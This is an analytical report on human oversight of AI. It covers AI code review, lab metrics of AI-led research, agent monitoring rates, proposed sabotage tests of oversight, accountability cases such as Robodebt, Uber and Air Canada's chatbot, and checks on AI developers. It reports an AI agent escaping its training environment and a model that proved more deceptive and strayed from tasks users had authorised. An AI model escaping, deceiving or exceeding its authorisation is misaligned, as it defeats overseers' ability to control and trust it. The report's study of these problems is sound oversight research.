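The main finding held up, but saying that workers "reduced" the gap could mislead. The gap barely changed after the tool arrived, which fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that the tool neither significantly narrowed nor widened racial disparities. Workers instead avoided the much larger gap that following the tool would have produced. The estimate of that larger gap assumes the county would have investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, or 58% of all the children. If the county had investigated only the highest-risk group, for whom workers needed approval to decline an investigation, the gap would have been 11.7 points, which is still wider than the workers' gap.

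The corrected data reversed another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, workers using the tool were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think neither analysis shows which is more accurate. They also warn that an investigation can change what later happens to a child, and that workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

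Algorithms can worsen disparities, but in a field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), access to an algorithm's score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

### Doctors who get used to AI

The workers in Allegheny County could recognise a bad score because they knew how to judge a family without one. Someone who relies on AI for long enough might lose that ability.

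Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how well doctors at four Polish clinics performed colonoscopies without AI before and after they had become used to having it. The clinics began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on live video from inside the bowel, but they still did some examinations without it, depending on the date. A standard measure of doctors' skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

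In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since the data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

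It is less clear that the doctors had lost skill, because the researchers did not randomly assign clinics to adopt AI and other things may have changed at the same time. The workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors' results with AI support these doubts. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools help, but the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, less often than before they had any AI.

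A stronger study would introduce AI at different clinics on randomly chosen dates and have specialists check recordings of the examinations for missed growths. Until someone runs one, the Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well their doctors perform without AI. Airlines face the same problem with autopilots, and since 2013 the American aviation regulator has encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

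Some evidence suggests a similar effect in programming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. That is a failure to learn a skill rather than the loss of one, but either would leave a company with fewer people able to check its AI's work. Anthropic has found that some of its engineers worry about becoming less able to supervise Claude.

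### More code than people can review

Software companies have long had programmers submit each proposed change, called a pull request, for a colleague to review, normally before it becomes part of the product. AI has made writing code much faster, but people still read it at the same speed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. Submissions rose from 21.2 changes a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026.

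The developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each person's output with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. They attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase in output to AI use. Output also rose for everyone at once, and they can't tell whether better AI or something else caused that part of the increase. Even the 1.5-fold estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

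The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company filled the gap with AI reviewers.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

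These percentages don't show how much the volume of changes grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. The number that a reviewer commented on therefore rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more careful review in total than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The share of changes that the company later had to reverse did not rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good, or much of the earlier human review had added little. Problems may also not have appeared yet, since the reversal rate does not capture undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to repair in two years. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They studied one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, though *On Autopilot?* (2026) found something similar in open-source projects. People there closed most changes made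 jointly by a person and an AI without explicitly reviewing them.

### How AI developers measure human direction

This company sells customer-support software, but at an AI developer, unread code could help train the next model, and a flaw in that code might spread to every product built on the model. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies have also published figures that seem to show how far people still direct the work, but each measures something different.

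Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) report in *How to govern self-improving AI* that Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that OpenAI's "agent workdays" per researcher rose elevenfold in five months.

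| Developer | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 88% | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | How much the person did |
| Anthropic | 26% | Research and development work that Claude led | Whether the supervisor understood the work |
| Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code that its models wrote | Whether anyone read the code |
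| OpenAI | Elevenfold rise | Days of work by AI agents per researcher | Whether the work was useful |

The first two figures, 12% for Google DeepMind and 26% for Anthropic, are not directly comparable as shares of work that AI does alone. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Google DeepMind might well count the same task as one that needed a human. Anthropic also found no work that Claude did with full autonomy, so on a measure like Google DeepMind's it might report that people were involved in everything.

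Anthropic based its figure on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site. Claude investigated how staff had done the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much the AI had contributed. An outside body could check these ratings by having people rate a few hundred of the same tasks.

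The same report describes how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. In August, an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent actions, or roughly 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and sends around 50 of them to people. Automatic filtering is unavoidable at this scale, but it means that software chooses the one flagged transcript in 2,000 that a person sees. The low blocking rate alone doesn't show whether the agents behave well or the monitor misses things.

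Writing more code is also different from making faster progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied that this did not mean eight times as much research. Kwa estimated that coding agents had still more than doubled what a researcher could achieve, if the new code was as good as the old. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and according to a note on the piece, Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

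METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Other analyses of the test results gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's word for much of the finding.

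### Approving work and understanding it

None of the companies' figures measure whether anyone understands what the AI has built. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition of AI-led work requires a person to approve the result but not to understand it. OpenAI publishes how often people have to step in, but someone may step in after a program crashes without knowing why it crashed. Neither company has said what level of any of these measures would make it slow down.

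Some staff describe the difference themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first had written. These three people, from two companies, may not be typical, but the problem should appear first in workplaces like theirs.

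The division of work looks healthier among ordinary users of a coding assistant. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. A person can direct work well at that level, as an architect does without laying bricks, but they need to know enough about the details to tell when something is wrong.

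Programmers have always used tools that few of them could explain, such as the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the machine. But the people who wrote the compiler can explain it. If an AI writes part of a training system and nobody studies it, there may be nobody who can explain that part. A manager who approved that work could accept the blame for a disaster but could not explain how it happened, and accountability in Bovens's sense requires an explanation.

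Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to prevent this. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. Together, they would need to understand its design and how it runs thoroughly, and its results well. They wouldn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that. If they failed, work on that part would stop until they understood it.

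Comprehension audits suit a company that produces far more than anyone can read, because auditors need only a sample and staff never know which piece they will have to explain. Earlier experiments found that people check a machine's output more carefully when they expect to answer for it. But nobody has shown that they work at a frontier developer. A team might pass by memorising a good summary, so auditors would need to ask questions that the summary didn't cover. The audits would also slow a company down, which gives each developer a reason to wait for its rivals to go first.

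### The AI Security Institute's letter

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has considered whether oversight is keeping pace across the industry. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave their conclusion in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written on 29 November. Burnham read the conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, when he also announced the principles behind his Manchester Compact.

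The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors' view that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They say that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also say that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

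The letter is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The institute has tested many frontier models, so its judgement deserves more weight than most commentary, but it is also part of the government whose proposals the letter helped to support. The directors were more cautious than Burnham, who told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is not evidence that they will fail. But the companies building these systems should have to show that the techniques will work, as a drug company has to show that its drug is safe.

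A developer could test its oversight of AI by planting errors, as researchers did with radiologists. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a developer would direct an AI to sabotage its research, for instance by tampering with an experiment, and record whether the usual oversight caught it. The developer could then publish the share of sabotage attempts caught, and repeat the test with each new model to see whether that share was falling.

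## Case reports on who answered when automated systems did harm

Case reports are detailed accounts of single failures that inquiries, courts and journalists have examined. They provide evidence of who has to explain a mistake, pay for it or lose a job when nobody catches it. Planting errors can show whether an overseer would catch a mistake, but not who would answer for a missed one.

### Robodebt

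Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax records gave only a yearly total. If someone didn't supply payslips, the system spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, her earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having misreported her income for six months and owing the benefit back.

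People then had to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The unlawful debts came to over A$1.7 billion, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023). The news agency AAP reports that some people went without food and some died by suicide as a result.

Several people had a chance to stop the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging did not fit the law. Members of the appeals tribunal later cancelled individual debts for the same reason. But the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the department did not change the system, so the decisions did not help other claimants. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not challenge the scheme's legality. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court test case.

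A full explanation came only in 2023, from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). It found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Many of its 57 recommendations address the checks that had failed. It recommended that the tribunal publish important decisions, that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that agencies let independent experts see their algorithms.

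In a sealed chapter, the Commission also recommended that authorities consider civil and criminal action against individuals. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still in the service received penalties such as fines and demotions, but those who had left could not be penalised. The Commission had asked parliament to close that gap, which let officials avoid penalties by leaving before anyone investigated them.

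The government refunded the victims' debts and in 2021 agreed to pay them another A$112 million, mainly as interest. SBS reports that this settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and the victims' lawyers reopened it. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

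AAP puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of the debts it had unlawfully claimed. Taxpayers bore that cost, including those who had received false debts.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and told them to repay their childcare benefits. A parent who had missed a signature or a small payment might have to return a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes.

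From 2013 to 2019, a model that learned from past cases helped choose which applications officials should examine. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed each selected application, but the model gave no reason for selecting it, so the official began with a suspicion they had no way to test.

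The model selected whom to investigate, but people had written the all-or-nothing repayment rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the repayments would have been just as harsh.

A parliamentary inquiry questioned ministers and officials in public, and in December 2020 it called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. This is the most dramatic political sanction in any of these cases, but it had little effect on the prime minister, Mark Rutte. An election was already due two months later, and Rutte returned to lead a coalition of the same four parties. The data protection authority fined the tax authority, so the money stayed within the state. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax authority.

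The Dutch government promised each wronged family at least €30,000 and was still settling claims in 2025. That minimum was much more per family than the Australian victims received, but the Dutch families had also faced larger demands and waited just as long.

### A test car in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the official US accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the person in the driver's seat to do so, but that person, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone.

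At 45 miles per hour, the car covered about 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds, more than twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop. Vasquez could probably have saved Herzberg, and so could Uber's managers, who had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. Fortune (2019) reports that the unit had no formal safety plan, and that Uber's later software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

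The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. The prosecutor who considered charges against the company found "no basis for criminal liability" and gave no reasons in her one-page letter (Polk, 2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

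Vasquez deserved some of the blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had made her attention the only safeguard, on a repetitive route where the car usually drove itself without trouble. She was the only one to face criminal punishment, which makes this close to a textbook case of a moral crumple zone. It may still be hard to prove that a company committed a crime, and a prosecutor should not bring a case she expects to lose, but this prosecutor could have explained why she expected to lose.

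Arizona's part in the crash attracted less attention. In 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber then moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona require an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers.

### A jury divides the blame

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

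In August 2025, a jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and done more to keep them watching the road. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled separately, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Electrek, 2026).

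Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019, and that such verdicts would lead manufacturers to leave out safety features. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the appeal in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which called such liability an "innovation tax".

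Tesla's best argument is that a driver who presses the accelerator has taken over part of the driving. Its argument about what was possible in 2019 is weaker, because Cadillac had been selling a car since 2017 whose assistance system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. It is fair to ask a jury whether those features would have stopped McGee from reaching for his phone.

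The worry about deterring safety features is reasonable too, but if drivers always took all the blame, carmakers would have little financial reason to keep drivers watching the road.

Tesla also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes. If it won only that point, it would still have to pay about $170 million.

### A chatbot's promise

The smallest case was the quickest to resolve. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

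An Air Canada employee admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02.

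Moffatt had no lawyer and won in 15 months, largely because of a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was, but this didn't matter because Rivers needed to know only what the chatbot had told the customer and whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure the answer was accurate.

### Cars with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty, driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and found they couldn't give anyone a ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The notice is not a fine, but it goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants the permits driverless cars need and can restrict or suspend them.

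This fits the technology better than a ticket for one car would, because all of a company's cars run much the same software.

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its power over permits to bar Waymo from California's freeways. Three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo says the incidents near the construction site caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV found that such incursions had continued despite earlier corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo fixes the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

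The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was the company's second such halt of the year, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The public did not learn of the ban until six days after it took effect, even though the DMV considered the danger imminent.

Stopping a safe automated driver can also hurt people. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that held on freeways, a ban that moved passengers into ordinary cars would lead to 100 injury crashes for every 18 that Waymo's cars would have had.

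However, that figure may not hold on freeways. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so most of the miles were probably on city streets. The figure also counts past crashes, while the DMV was worried about one that hadn't happened yet, such as a car hitting a road crew at full speed. Banning Waymo from freeways while letting it continue in cities was a sensible compromise. To decide how long the ban should last, the DMV needs crash rates for freeways alone, preferably from someone other than Waymo.

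Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise later admitted sending federal investigators a false report, and its owner, General Motors, closed the taxi business.

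### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who had to explain | Who faced a sanction | Who received money | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials and ministers, to a Royal Commission | Some officials | Hundreds of thousands of claimants | 4 years to stop; some payments after 13 |
| Dutch benefits | Officials and ministers, to parliament | The cabinet; the tax authority | Wronged families | Over 7 years from the model's introduction to the resignation |
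| Uber | Uber and its driver, to the NTSB | The driver | The victim's family, in a private settlement | 20 months to the official report; 5 years to the sentence |
| Tesla | Tesla and the driver, to a jury | Tesla, if the verdict survives | The victims, from the driver and perhaps from Tesla | 6 years to the verdict |
| Air Canada | The airline, to a tribunal | Nobody, beyond the compensation | The passenger | 15 months |
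| Waymo | Waymo, to the DMV | Waymo | Nobody, as no one was reported hurt | The ban came before any reported injury |

In every case an organisation could answer for the system, although Air Canada tried to deny it. The disputes were about how much each party was to blame and who could prove it. Moffatt could prove the airline's error with a screenshot, while Robodebt's victims needed an inquiry that could demand the government's documents. In the Tesla case, the victims' lawyers suggested that the company had deleted data from the crash. Tesla says the judge rejected the claim that it had destroyed evidence in bad faith. Requiring companies to hand crash data to a neutral body would prevent much of this argument.

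California was the only authority to act before anyone was reported hurt, and it could do so because Waymo needed its permission to operate. Courts and inquiries could act only after someone had been harmed. The Australian and Dutch agencies needed no outside permit for their systems, and both systems ran for years despite individual appeals.

These cases can't show how often anyone answers for automated harm, because people write about failures that become scandals. A system that wrongly refuses a few people a year and corrects itself when they complain doesn't lead to a Royal Commission, and neither does one whose victims never find out. Successful lawsuits are also unusual. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Autopilot had been implicated in over a dozen American deaths before any court made a significant finding against Tesla. The victims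 in the Benavides case were bystanders, whereas most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver whom a jury found 67% responsible would have received no damages.

A better estimate would come from following every automated decision of one kind and recording how many people challenged the decision, how many won and how long they waited. The Royal Commission proposed a body to audit automated decisions, and that body could collect these figures.

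### From simple rules to advanced AI

Robodebt used arithmetic that a claimant could check with a calculator. The Dutch model learned from data, but it only ranked files for inspection. The self-driving cars are closer to today's advanced AI, because nobody can work out their behaviour from a list of rules.

The institutional failures could easily happen again with better technology. Officials kept a profitable scheme going after lawyers had warned them about it, and they made the people accused under it prove their innocence. A more capable model would not remove the temptation to do either, and it could make the accusations more convincing.

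Proving an error would be harder, though. Australian lawyers could challenge averaging in court because it was a single rule that applied to everyone. If an AI agent had instead read each person's file and written a different plausible reason for each debt, every claimant would have had to fight a separate argument, and lawyers might never have found a common flaw. An auditor could look for one by rerunning a sample of cases, but only if the agency had kept the exact version of the model it used. But an agent that could read payslips might have avoided most of the false debts.

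Slow accountability would also matter more with advanced AI. Australia could still refund money four years late. Every operator in these cases could switch its system off once it decided to, and the harm was never too large for the operator to pay for.

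## Case reports on who has been able to constrain an AI developer

An operator that can switch off its AI system may not want to, so someone else must be able to force it to do so. Since 2023, company directors, state officials, courts and the US government have all tried to restrain frontier model developers or their executives.

### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and investors had no vote. Few companies had a stronger internal check on paper.

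On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. By the following Wednesday OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

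A law firm that reviewed the episode found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board had the power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. Money was probably part of the reason employees sided with Altman, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. But the board also made it easy for them to side with him by explaining the dismissal in only one sentence. A fuller explanation would have given them reasons to weigh against their financial interest, though it might not have saved the decision.

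### What two attorneys general obtained

A year later OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, partly to make it easier to raise money. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based. Both are elected, and both can sue a charity that lets its assets be used for private purposes. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

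Under the final terms of October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors while owning only about 26% of its shares. The Foundation's safety committee gained the power to halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and set aside shareholders' returns.

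These terms are stronger than those in any of the three American state laws on frontier models, none of which lets anyone stop a release on safety grounds. But when the deal took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so any decision to overrule the company would mostly be made by the company's own directors. It helps a little that the safety committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but not join the board.

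The attorneys general succeeded where the board had failed partly because OpenAI could not easily restructure over their objections, and employees could not change that by threatening to work for Microsoft. But the attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic, Google and Meta had not, so the same officials could not use charity law to demand a safety committee from them.

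### Anthropic's trust and its pause promise

Anthropic has a different internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and a special class of stock lets them choose and remove some of its directors. Anthropic designed that share of the board to grow into a majority. The trustees can't block a model themselves, so they would have to appoint directors willing to overrule the chief executive. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

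The Trust has not faced a public crisis like the one OpenAI's board faced in November 2023. Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 could make such a crisis harder to survive. If the directors appointed by the trustees forced a pause, the share price could fall the same day, and employees with much of their wealth in shares would have the same reason to side with the chief executive as OpenAI's employees had.

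Listing Anthropic's shares would make one kind of lawsuit against its directors easier to bring. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors fail to do so, but only if those shareholders own at least 2% of the company or, once its shares are listed, at least $2 million worth. If Anthropic were worth $500 billion, listing would lower the minimum stake from $10 billion to $2 million. Only shareholders can bring the claim, though, and some might sue because they thought the company had been too cautious.

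The Trust also did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its best-known promise. The company's first safety framework, published in 2023, committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. The new version described a delay if the company judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

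Kaplan may be right about that, and changing a promise openly is better than quietly breaking it. But the original promise mattered most when keeping it would mean Anthropic losing its place, and the new one does not cover that situation. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company had sole power to release itself from its promise.

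### OpenAI stops itself

Developers sometimes stop without anyone forcing them to. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. A Reuters report of 28 September quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

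This is better evidence of restraint than any published framework, because OpenAI gave up a launch when doing so stood to benefit its competitors. The restraint also held, in that the company released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But OpenAI chose the tests and the pass mark, and it decided when to resume. Outsiders could not tell whether two months was enough to fix the problem or only enough to pass the tests.

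### Assessors who can look but not stop

Both companies have since given outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or what happens inside them. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

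| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| **Can the company veto a report?** | No | No, the assessors publish independently |
| **Can it redact?** | Yes, narrowly | Yes, confidential information |
| **Can it delay publication?** | The announcement's main terms concern redaction | It can ask |
| **Can the assessor stop a model?** | No | No |

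Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment showed that a right to redact can matter a great deal even if the company describes it as narrow. A right to ask for delay is weaker in principle, because the assessor can refuse, but an assessor that wants to keep its access next year may find it hard to refuse often.

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish. If its staff found that a model was dangerous days before its planned release, they could write a report, but the company could still release the model. Statutory audits, which begin in Illinois in 2028, will not change that. A regulator could change it if the law required the company to send it the unredacted report and let it postpone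 the release.

### The Pentagon's contract

The most public attempt to constrain a developer was the dispute in which the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) tried to constrain Anthropic. Anthropic was also trying to constrain the department, so the dispute tests each side's power to refuse the other's demands.

Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic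 could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

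On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that it is essential.

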